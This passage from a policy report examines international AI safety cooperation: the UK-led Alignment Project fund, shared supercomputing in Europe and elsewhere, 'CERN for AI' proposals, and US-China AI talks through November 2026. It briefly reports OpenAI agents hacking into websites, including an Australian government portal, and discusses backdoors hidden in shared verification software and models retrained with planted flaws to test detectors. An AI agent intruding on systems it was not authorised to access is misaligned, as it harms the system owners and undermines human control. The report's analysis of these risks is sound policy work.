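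A panel that excluded the research sponsors assessed the full applications, and a selection board then chose among them. Excluding the sponsors was a good precaution, because people who have spent a month improving a proposal are likely to want it funded. But the sponsors had already helped decide which proposals reached the panel. Canada, Australia and the companies could apply their own criteria at the end, but Britain wrote the questions and its staff made the first selection. The other funders therefore delegated more to the British government than to an international panel.

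The grant to LawZero, one of 60 recipients, raises a question about independence because Bengio founded the non-profit and also sits on the project's advisory board. This does not show that anyone behaved improperly, since the board advises on research directions and the rules required the institute to consider conflicts of interest. Alignment is also a small field, and its leading experts are often the strongest applicants. A published note on who stepped aside from which decision would still help outsiders trust the result, particularly in countries that do not already trust Britain.

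The companies' role is also a concern, because OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the money for research that might show its own products to be unsafe, and any funder may score the applications. OpenAI says that Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer its grant, which puts some distance between the company and the researchers. Applications must also meet all five common criteria. These safeguards seem reasonable for a fund that pays for basic research, but they would be too weak for one that paid for audits of OpenAI's models.

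### What the grants pay for

Grants can cover salaries, materials, software and travel. Researchers can also ask for cloud computing, and for dedicated machines if their work needs extra security. This matters because experiments on large models cost more than most university departments can afford. The institute pays monthly, after the work is done and the researchers have reported on agreed milestones, so it can stop paying a project that is failing. Small organisations without savings may find this difficult, but the institute can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

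The projects vary widely. LawZero's project has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should be made to forget.

In Canada, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta wants to estimate the rates of AI failures so rare that ordinary testing would miss them. To be 95% sure that a model fails less than once in a million uses, an evaluator needs to run about three million tests without a failure, assuming the tests are independent. Few laboratories can run that many for every kind of failure, so a statistical method that needs fewer tests would be valuable to every laboratory.

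Results are scarce so far. In August 2026 UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described the grants and support on offer but no findings. It is too early to judge the fund, because it recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months and the longest could run into 2028. The institute recommends only four to six months for projects it funds directly, so some of those should have reported by the end of 2026. Recipients must submit a final report, but any limits on publication depend on the funder and the project. CERN's convention, by contrast, made open results the general rule.

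The second round has not happened as planned. In February DSIT said it would open in the summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* also listed a summer opening. By August UK AISI called a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The most likely explanation is that the money had run out. In March the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan had described the project as distributing up to £27 million (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*), and by August UK AISI said the first round alone had awarded more than that. In that case, a second round would have needed new contributions, which would have shown whether the other governments wanted to keep paying.

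### How much comes from other governments

Public funders outside Britain probably contributed very little of the £27 million. Canada's $1 million is the only sum that any of them has announced separately. Brooks does not specify the currency, but the contribution is worth about £540,000, or 2% of the total, if it is in Canadian dollars, and just under 3% if it is in American dollars. Australia may have added more, but the British announcements don't give an amount. OpenAI gave between seven and ten times as much as Canada.

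Some of the total may also be computing time. When the fund began with £15 million, Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and the government did not say whether the £15 million included them. If so, up to a third of the launch funding could be spent only on Amazon's computing services.

The project's researchers are therefore more international than its public funding. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the project is shallow for Canada, which paid a modest sum to its own scientists and may well have funded similar work anyway. It is deeper for Britain, which invited researchers worldwide to compete for a fund it leads.

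The fund offers some evidence that one step in cooperation can lead to another. The British institute that runs it grew out of preparations for the Bletchley summit, and all three governments that contribute belong to the international network of institutes. The earlier steps had thus given these governments staff who knew each other and could judge proposals. However, Britain, Canada and Australia are also old allies used to working together, and most of the network's other members have not joined the fund. Their alliance may explain the fund at least as well as the network does.

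Private and national programmes put its size in perspective. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift, £27 million is about $36 million.

| Programme | Sum | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million, about $36 million | Governments, companies and charities |
| Safeguarded AI, announced in 2024 | £59 million | ARIA alone |
| Technical alignment grants in 2024 | About $12 million | Open Philanthropy |
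| AI Safety Fund, one group of 11 grants | Over $5 million | Private funders |
| Grants announced in 2026 | $160 million | Resolution, a private funder |

The figures for ARIA and Open Philanthropy come from Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and those for the AI Safety Fund from the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They cover different periods, and announced money may not have been paid yet, so only large differences are informative. One British agency committed more than twice as much to a single national programme as 16 funders from several countries put into the joint one. Resolution's announced sum is more than four times the joint fund.

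The Alignment Project's initial funding in 2025 was already more than Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder in the field, had spent on technical alignment the year before. But scientists can get money for safety research without governments cooperating. Joint public funding has to offer something else, such as access to several countries' expertise, or results that governments accept because they helped choose the research. That acceptance matters most between rival countries, and none of Britain's rivals is among the project's funders.

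### Which research could rivals share?

Scientists in rival countries already work together on AI safety without a joint fund. Since 2017, researchers in China have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author. The open question is what their governments could safely support. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* examines four risks:

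- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help a rival to catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose secrets about AI or about something else, such as a country's power grid.
- It could give a hostile partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The researchers then consider these risks in four areas of work. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and good practices. Infrastructure covers the computers and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

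They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas. A verification method usually confirms something the developer already knows, so it is unlikely to teach anyone how to build a stronger model. The parties can also limit what it reveals. The researchers compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. Protocols mostly record knowledge that all sides share, so they need not reveal anything new.

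Infrastructure is riskier because it is useful for almost anything. A computer that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Evaluations can reveal ways to improve models, because evaluators try to draw out a model's best performance and their methods can also help other developers. After researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, developers built the idea into later products. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives a hostile developer a target to train towards.

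### Testing the ranking

Some examples in the same analysis don't fit the ranking. Every area includes some work that rivals could share fairly safely and some that they could not.

| Area | Easier to share | Harder to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Open methods for checking how much computing a training run used | Devices that require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Detailed practices for national security |
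| Infrastructure | Open software for running tests | A shared computing cluster |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Tests of hacking or weapons skills |

The differences within an area seem at least as large as those between areas. A ministry that followed the ranking too literally might approve a chip project because it counts as verification, and reject a harmless test of biased answers because it counts as evaluation. It would do better to assess each proposal against the four risks. The ranking is still a reasonable guide to where to look first, and the researchers say that rivals need not avoid the harder areas.

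The ranking also reflects the likelihood of harm more than its severity. A backdoor hidden in a shared set of test questions would make some scores wrong, but a partner that hid one in the system for verifying an AI agreement could train a forbidden model for years while appearing to comply. The researchers suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. That would help, but an intelligence service could pay more for the same flaw and keep it secret.

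There is some historical support for joint work on verification. The American and Soviet governments measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, when they would not have shared most other weapons research. But they had signed a limit on those tests 14 years earlier, so both knew what they needed to measure. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement doesn't limit how developers train AI models, so a project to verify training might have no agreed limit to check. Starting early could still be worthwhile, because the first sulphur measurements came before the sulphur treaties and made the later treaties possible.

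AI cooperation so far provides less evidence about which areas are harder to cooperate on. The safety institutes have put much of their joint effort into evaluations, supposedly one of the harder areas. But the institutes belong mostly to allied governments and tested mostly public models, so their work does not refute a ranking meant for rival governments.

Protocols may be an easy area for cooperation partly because they achieve less. A protocol that records what everyone already knows will expose few secrets, but it may not change what anyone does. The researchers deliberately left the benefits of each area for others to study, so a government cannot use their ranking to decide which project is most worth its risks. Verification looks stronger than protocols on that question, because a government that can check a rival's promise has less to fear from making its own.

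A state can also share safety work without a joint programme. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States benefited from making Soviet weapons harder to misuse, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A method that stopped AI systems from copying themselves without permission might be similar, if its owner could explain it without describing the model.

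### When safety research makes AI more capable

Some safety methods also make AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people. The revenue helped fund larger models.

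People object to this effect for two reasons. A security official may fear that a rival will benefit, while a safety researcher may fear that stronger systems will arrive before anyone can control them, whichever country builds them. Publishing the results lets everyone use them, but it doesn't fully address either concern, because the country that is behind may gain more and the technology still advances.

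One of the Alignment Project's own grants shows how hard it can be to separate safety research from capabilities research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict, which could help developers steer models towards safe behaviour. According to UK AISI, the project will also test whether a change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance, which would be useful even to a company with no interest in safety.

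Defenders of such research can point to its small scale. The average grant from the fund is about £450,000, while the largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure. The companies will probably find any better training method without a university's help. This argument is fairly strong for small improvements but weaker for new ideas, because learning from human feedback also began with a few researchers and modest experiments.

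Projects also differ greatly in how much they advance AI capabilities as a side effect. Methods for estimating rare failures, or for confirming which data a company trained a model on, should add little to the model's abilities. A joint fund could therefore reduce the problem by favoring projects like these when proposals are otherwise equal. None of the Alignment Project's five criteria directly covers whether the research might make AI more capable. Adding such a criterion would take the funders very little effort, and rivals would almost certainly insist on it before they paid into the same fund.

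## Shared computing for academic researchers, 2018 to 2026

Research on large AI models often needs more computers than a university owns. Memory is the first limit. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and many GPUs used in research hold 80 gigabytes or less, so a researcher needs at least two just to run the model. Retraining the whole model by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, which requires at least 14 GPUs. Retraining Llama 3.1 405B, the public model that the safety institutes tested in 2024, would require at least 81.

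Training a frontier model from scratch is far beyond the means of academic groups. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2 took. It describes another 10,000-fold increase as possible by 2030, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Governments can help by sharing computers. They then have to settle who owns each computer, who may apply to use it, how to divide the time and who checks what users do.

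Sharing computing time brings smaller gains than sharing a laboratory like CERN, because only one researcher can use a given GPU-hour, while every member of CERN can use the same discovery. A small country mainly gains scale. With a 3% share of a very large machine, it could in principle use the whole machine for eleven days a year, which suits a single large experiment but is no use for some other research.

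### The European supercomputing partnership

EuroHPC is the largest working example of shared computing. The EU established it on 28 September 2018, according to CORDIS's *Leading the way in European Supercomputing*. Wood's *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (2025) describes a board of the European Commission, 36 participating states and three private members. Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and Britain have seats though they are outside the EU.

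The European Commission's *Partnership Fiche* (2022) estimated the total budget at about €7 billion, with €3.08 billion each from the EU and the participating states and €900 million from private members. In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* raised the EU's contribution to up to €4.12 billion, provided the participating states at least match it.

The EU and the host countries split the cost of each machine and divide its computing time in similar proportions. The EU paid half of the €568 million for the largest machines and 35% of the €153 million for a group of smaller ones. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* gives EuroHPC's share of the time as 35–50%, depending on the machine.

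Eleven countries, including Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, which are not in the EU, paid for half of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. According to LUMI's *Get Started*, these countries divide their half of the computing time in proportion to what each contributed, and each allocates its share under its own rules. EuroHPC allocates the other half to applicants from across Europe. Research funders would call the national half a virtual pot and the EuroHPC half a common pot. A researcher in Finland can apply to either, so a good project has a second chance if one panel rejects it.

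Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) reports that Norway is paying €20.4 million for just over 3% of the next machine, LUMI-AI, and that this share alone will have more computing power and storage than Olivia, the most powerful supercomputer in Norway. Sigma2 is the Norwegian partner in the project, so it has a reason to present the deal favourably, but the comparison should be easy to check once the machine is running.

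PRACE, an earlier and looser partnership, helped EuroHPC get started. Since 2010 it had run a competition in which scientists from different countries applied for time on Europe's best machines. When the first EuroHPC supercomputers opened, PRACE reviewed the applications for them, and EuroHPC took over only at the end of 2022. This is fairly strong evidence that one step helped the next, because PRACE had spent a decade building the review process EuroHPC used and scientists' trust in it. However, the evidence comes from European science, where governments had few secrets to protect from each other.

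### Who gets the hours

EuroHPC offers computing time through several standing calls. The table follows Wood's account, except for the terms of the AI call, which come from EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025).

| Call | Meant for | Wait after the cut-off date | Length of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Short tests of how well a program runs | 2 weeks | 2 or 3 months |
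| Development | Writing and improving programs | 2 weeks | 6 or 12 months |
| AI for science | Research that relies on AI models | Up to 1 month | 6 months |
| Regular | Projects that need large resources | 4 months | 12 months |
| Extreme scale | The very largest projects | 6 months | 12 months |

For the AI call, technical staff check that a project can run on the machine, and outside experts judge its excellence, its likely impact and the quality of its plan. EuroHPC then makes awards in the order that proposals arrive. This is quick, but a sound proposal that arrives early may get computing hours that an outstanding one needs a week later. Ethical AI is among the call's subjects, but none of the three criteria concerns safety.

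Access is free. In return, users acknowledge the machine in their publications, help to publicise the results and submit a final report. The operator's software records how many hours each project uses, but the operator cannot tell from those records whether a user trained the model described in the application or a more dangerous one. This is a weakness for AI, though it hardly matters for weather forecasting, and a scheme that included rivals would need a better way to check what users train.

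Who can apply to use a EuroHPC machine depends on when EuroHPC bought it. For machines bought after 2020, applicants must be in an EU country or one associated with Horizon Europe or Digital Europe, two EU funding programmes. Older machines are open to researchers in countries that took part in the previous research programme, Horizon 2020, so British scientists could use them before Britain joined EuroHPC in 2024. American and Chinese universities cannot apply in their own right.

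### AI Factories and gigafactories

Since 2024 the EU has added AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer with staff who help people use it. EuroHPC JU (2026) counts 19 of them, along with 13 smaller centres that extend their services. The factories mainly serve start-ups and small companies. LUMI-AI will also be open to other researchers, but an academic who wants to study deceptive models will compete for staff and computing time with the firms the programme was designed to help.

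The new machines are arriving slowly. EuroHPC chose Finland to host LUMI-AI in December 2024, called for tenders in May 2025 and signed the €388 million contract in August 2026. Users should get access in the second half of 2027. Poznań in Poland was among the first 13 sites, but EuroHPC JU's *Documents* shows that the board's approval to seek a supplier for the Poznań supercomputer was published only in November 2026.

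EU documents describe AI gigafactories with more than 100,000 advanced chips each, compared with about 25,000 in the largest AI Factory. Each gigafactory would cost €3–5 billion. The EU will pay at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match that. Companies and other partners cover the rest, as well as the running costs.

Each public funder gets access time in proportion to what it pays. If the EU paid the full 17% for a gigafactory of 100,000 chips, it would control the equivalent of 17,000 chips, or about 149 million GPU-hours a year. Public bodies could use this time for free, and every January the operator would have to submit an audit of how it was used. But the regulation also lets the EU give free time to projects that develop open frontier models. People who worry mainly that AI is advancing too fast would not count this use as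 a safety measure.

EuroHPC opened the competition to build gigafactories at the end of July 2026, so none of this capacity exists yet.

### Schemes for everyone else

Most poorer countries have no way to access EuroHPC. One response was the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which the Swiss foreign ministry and the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne launched in January 2024. Their partners included Data Science Africa and the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI. ICAIN aims to match scientific projects in developing countries with supercomputers and people who know how to use them. Katharina Frey of the Swiss foreign ministry told SWI swissinfo.ch that most of the world lacked the computing power that a handful of companies had.

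ICAIN can draw on two powerful machines, LUMI and Switzerland's Alps, which has over 10,000 GPUs. But these add to ICAIN's capacity only when someone sets aside hours for its users, and it is unclear how much computing time has reached researchers in Africa. The founders planned to finish setting up the network by 2025, and the Swiss government still promotes it.

Switzerland's own programme is more definite. Swissnex's *Compute Grants & Collaboration Projects with the Swiss AI Initiative* advertises access to millions of GPU-hours on the Alps supercomputer for universities and public research bodies, and encourages international projects. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, a large grant lasts one year and can exceed 500,000 GPU-hours. Administrations, charities and small firms can join such a project as partners without using the computer. The programme may be the easiest route to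 shared computing for a foreign laboratory that already knows a Swiss one.

Governments have also discussed exchanging time between national facilities. In January 2024, Britain and Canada signed a memorandum promising to look for ways to share computing for AI research. It did not commit either country to a set number of hours, and it is hard to identify research that depended on it.

The United Nations has made the broadest proposals. In 2024 an advisory body to the Secretary-General suggested a global fund for AI that would accept money and in-kind contributions. Among other things, the fund would provide shared computing for developers in countries that could not afford their own. Companies could donate unused computing time at little cost, but this is the least reliable kind of contribution because they will want the time back when their customers need it. By late 2026 the fund had not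 become a regular source of computing for researchers.

| Scheme | Capacity by late 2026 | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | Over 30,000 GPUs, before counting the newest machines | Researchers and firms in EU and associated countries |
| AI gigafactories | None | Similar, with security limits on outsiders |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Millions of GPU-hours on Alps | Universities and public research bodies |
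| ICAIN | Access to Alps and LUMI; hours delivered unclear | Projects for developing countries |
| British–Canadian memorandum | No fixed amount | To be agreed |
| Proposed UN fund | No regular supply | Countries without adequate computing |

The United States began its National AI Research Resource pilot in 2024. The pilot combines time on government supercomputers with cloud credits and other help from companies. Applicants must work in the United States, and the first call for proposals gave priority to research on safe and trustworthy AI. An international scheme for safety research could adopt that priority along with EuroHPC's rules on sharing a machine between countries.

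### What 1,000 GPUs would allow

If several governments set aside 1,000 GPUs for safety research, they would supply 1,000 × 8,760, or 8.76 million, GPU-hours a year. With an equal split, each of 60 projects, the number in the Alignment Project's first round, would get 146,000 GPU-hours, or about 17 GPUs running day and night.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, the whole pool would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year. That is a little over 60% of the computation used to train GPT-4, but only a fortieth of the estimated 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Developers have released stronger models since. Much of EuroHPC's equipment is older than the H100, and an Nvidia A100 at the same efficiency would do about a third as much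 work per hour.

The next table applies these assumptions to some possible studies. Its figures are based on about six operations per weight for each token in training and two in ordinary use, and on the assumption that GPUs run at a quarter of their training speed when they generate text.

| Study | GPU-hours | Within one project's 146,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a 70-billion-weight model on 1 billion tokens | 300 | Yes, about 500 times |
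| Run 3 million tests of 1,000 tokens each on the same model | 1,200 | Yes |
| Train a 7-billion-weight model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens | 58,000 | Yes, twice |
| Run 3 million agent tasks of 1 million tokens each on the 70-billion-weight model | 1.2 million | No |
| Train a model on the scale of GPT-4 | 14 million | No; it would take the whole pool 19 months |
| Train a model on the scale of Grok 4 | 350 million | No; it would take the whole pool 40 years |

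The real figures would be higher, because experiments fail and researchers repeat them. A project could still retrain a public model hundreds of times, planting a different hidden flaw each time, to find out whether another team's methods detect it. It could also study what happens inside a large model as it answers, or run the three million tests needed to check for failures that occur once in a million times. Those tests take little computing for a chatbot's short answers, but a lot for agents that work for hours.

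The pool would not let academics study how a dangerous ability emerges during the training of a frontier model, or test whether a safety method that must run throughout training still works at that size. They could test smaller models and extrapolate, but a method that works on a model with 7 billion weights may fail on one that is much larger and better at detecting tests. A university also can't examine a closed model's weights unless the developer shares them, however much computing time it has.

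Governments may find it harder to agree to reserve a pool of 1,000 GPUs for safety research than to pay for it. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the pool would cost $17.5 million a year, about half of the Alignment Project's first round. EuroHPC could also provide it from existing machines. It had 30,324 GPUs running in October 2025 and expected another 27,104 from three new supercomputers, all of which appeared in the world ranking of June 2026. The pool would use less than 2% of that total, but governments would have to agree that safety research deserves the time more than the climate scientists and start-ups now asking for it.

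### A "CERN for AI" or an allied project

Some people want governments to build something much larger together and call it a "CERN for AI", though they do not all mean the same thing. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have described ICAIN in this way, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared the planned gigafactories to CERN in February 2025. Neither is much like CERN, because ICAIN is a decentralised network with no central laboratory, and companies will pay for most of a gigafactory and use most of its computing time. A closer equivalent would be one publicly funded laboratory that trained large models for research and published its results.

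*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a different institution, a partnership among the United States, its allies and AI companies. The partnership itself would train frontier models at highly secure sites, so that no single company or government controlled the strongest ones. Allies would join partly to get access to advanced chips.

| | CERN-style laboratory | Allied partnership |
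|---|---|---|
| Members | Potentially any state that pays and accepts the rules | The United States, allies and companies |
| Secrecy | Open results by default | Weights and methods under guard |
| Purpose | Research that no member could afford alone | Safe development of frontier AI under joint control |
| Place of rivals | Could be members | Outside, with agreements to follow later |

Openness is a basic problem for the CERN model. CERN could publish its results because nobody expected them to have direct military use. If a joint laboratory trained a model that could help design a weapon, publishing the weights would make that help available to anyone. To keep the weights secret, the laboratory would have to decide which members and staff to trust, and it would begin to resemble the allied partnership.

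The allied plan is presented as more legitimate, more secure and less adversarial than a project run by one country or company. It would probably be more legitimate, since more governments would have a say. The claim that it would be less adversarial is harder to accept, because the Chinese government could find one closed project with the best chips and engineers of the United States and its allies more threatening than several competing companies. The plan also leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase, by which time those adversaries might have built a rival project.

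The project would start with a pilot that the partners would expand gradually if it worked. The hard part comes near the end, when companies would have to merge their own frontier projects into it. A pilot would teach the partners how to run a secure site together, but a company could join it and still refuse to give up its best model. Similarly, an untrustworthy partner could behave well while the stakes are low.

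Both plans could be delayed. LUMI-AI will have taken more than two and a half years from the choice of site to the first users, even with an experienced host and an established way of sharing costs. A new institution would first need a treaty or contract, a site and a power supply. Governments could shorten the wait by renting capacity or reserving part of a machine already under construction, but they would give up some control over the machine.

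Members would also depend on the countries that supply the chips. JUPITER in Germany, Europe's first machine able to perform a billion billion calculations a second, runs on processors from the American company Nvidia. heise online's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated* concludes that Europe cannot yet build such computers without American help. The United States could therefore shape a "CERN for AI" without joining it, by restricting chip exports to it. It might well want to, because a shared machine lets scientists use chips that their own countries may be unable to import.

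Security would be difficult in either case. RAND, an American research institute, ranks protection for AI models on five levels. According to the allied proposal, no company in 2024 met even the third level, which should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A university computing centre has hundreds of outside users and would probably do worse. The newer European machines will isolate users from each other more strictly, which may be enough for experiments on public models but would not be enough to protect a frontier model's weights from intelligence services.

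The objection that shared computers help everyone build stronger AI is the main reason that rivals find it hard to share infrastructure. It is serious for a laboratory or partnership set up to train frontier models, but weak for a pool of 1,000 GPUs. One project's 146,000 GPU-hours are about 1/2,400 of the computing that went into Grok 4, so a dishonest user could not get far towards a frontier model. Such a user could still retrain a public model for harmful purposes. Operators could reduce that risk by capping each award, releasing the hours in monthly instalments and inspecting a sample of the models that users train.

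## The United States, China and new world bodies, 2024 to 2026

Joint tests, research grants and shared computers have mostly linked allies. But American and Chinese developers build most of the strongest AI models, so arrangements that leave out either country address only part of the danger. The two governments first held formal talks on AI in 2024. By late November 2026, they had agreed on a few principles, a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China and the United Nations had also each started new bodies open to many more countries.

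### One meeting in Geneva and a promise about nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Delegations met for these talks only once before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to technology and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for global rules.

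In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This added little to what the United States had already promised with Britain and France in 2022. It was a slightly bigger commitment for China, which had not made that promise before. Neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command system, so neither can tell whether the promise has changed anything.

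The change of American president in January 2025 gives a rough test of whether these first steps led to later ones. The Geneva talks lapsed, and when the two governments resumed talks in 2026, different American officials were in charge. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, there was little further cooperation between the nuclear promise and the 2026 talks. The early talks may have given Chinese officials useful practice, but the later ones do not seem to have depended on them.

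### The agreements of May and September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Hackers were an obvious concern because Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public to stop them from exploiting it.

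The White House and the State Department led the American side in Geneva. In 2026 the Treasury took over much of the work, and officials discussed AI during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during economic and trade consultations just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. This arrangement is practical because the trade teams meet often and don't need a separate invitation, but it also makes it easy for either side to treat AI safety as something to trade for concessions on tariffs or chips.

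The September summit produced two versions of the same agreement. The American terms in the table come from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the Chinese terms come from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
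| Purpose | Meet on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version uses "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A channel limited to those systems might never carry a message about the AI agents that companies run today. Neither government seems to intend this limit, since Trump uses the term for AI in general, but the difference in wording could cause a dispute during an emergency.

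Otherwise the two versions match closely, unlike the governments' accounts of the Geneva talks. Neither defines an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what notice each side would give the other. Investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line. On 17 November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

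The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

### What a warning can tell the other side

Before the November talks, OpenAI had acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He called the hotline "a step in the right direction", but thought it was unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

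His doubt is well founded, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Suppose China finds an American agent inside a power company's network and thinks there is a 30% chance that the American government sent it. If Washington then phones to say it was an accident, China should still put the chance at 30%.

An early and detailed warning, by contrast, would be evidence that an intrusion was an accident. Suppose the American government would report half of accidental intrusions before China noticed them, but only one in ten deliberate attacks. If 30 out of 100 intrusions were attacks and 70 were accidents, China would receive early warnings of 3 attacks and 35 accidents. An early warning would therefore lower the chance that China had been attacked from 30% to 3 in 38, or about 8%.

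A channel can also make things worse, because a slow warning looks suspicious once two governments have promised to warn each other. In the same example, no early warning comes after 27 of the attacks and 35 of the accidents, so silence raises China's estimate of the chance of an attack from 30% to about 44%. The American government can only warn China quickly if American companies report accidents to it promptly, so the channel depends partly on domestic reporting rules.

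A channel also works only if the other side answers. The American and Chinese militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel run by technical staff might work better, because they could exchange routine messages and would not need a minister's permission to answer. The full title of *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar point by calling for "a habit of talking".

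### What Bessent expected from November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

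This was the most promising item in any of the talks because it could lead from statements to shared standards. If each side described how it tests a model for hacking skills, they could learn whether their results were comparable without giving each other access to a model. As with any such exchange, describing the tests in detail might reveal what the evaluators fear most.

It is unclear whether this exchange took place. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but public accounts of that meeting do not describe any sharing of test methods. Officials may have met separately without announcing it. There is also no public evidence that anyone has used the incident channel or rehearsed with it.

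### Four accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

The Chinese readout is the most cautious. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for stronger communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the foreign ministry also said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no specific safety mechanism.

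Bessent gave a stronger account on American television the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him describing the agreement in two ways: first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The second version allows far more than the first. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile because a person would react too slowly. The second version would allow this, which the first would seem to forbid, and would also let AI choose targets during an operation that a general had started.

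According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the meeting included the military agreement. More than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's (2026) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. That February, at a summit on military AI in Spain, both countries had also declined to endorse written principles that included human responsibility for AI weapons. About 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed them.

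Trump gave the other two accounts himself. He told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi thought it was "good to have at least minimum guardrails", and when asked what "minimum" meant, he said they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this shared opinion as an agreement in its headline, although the article quotes his remark about the definition.

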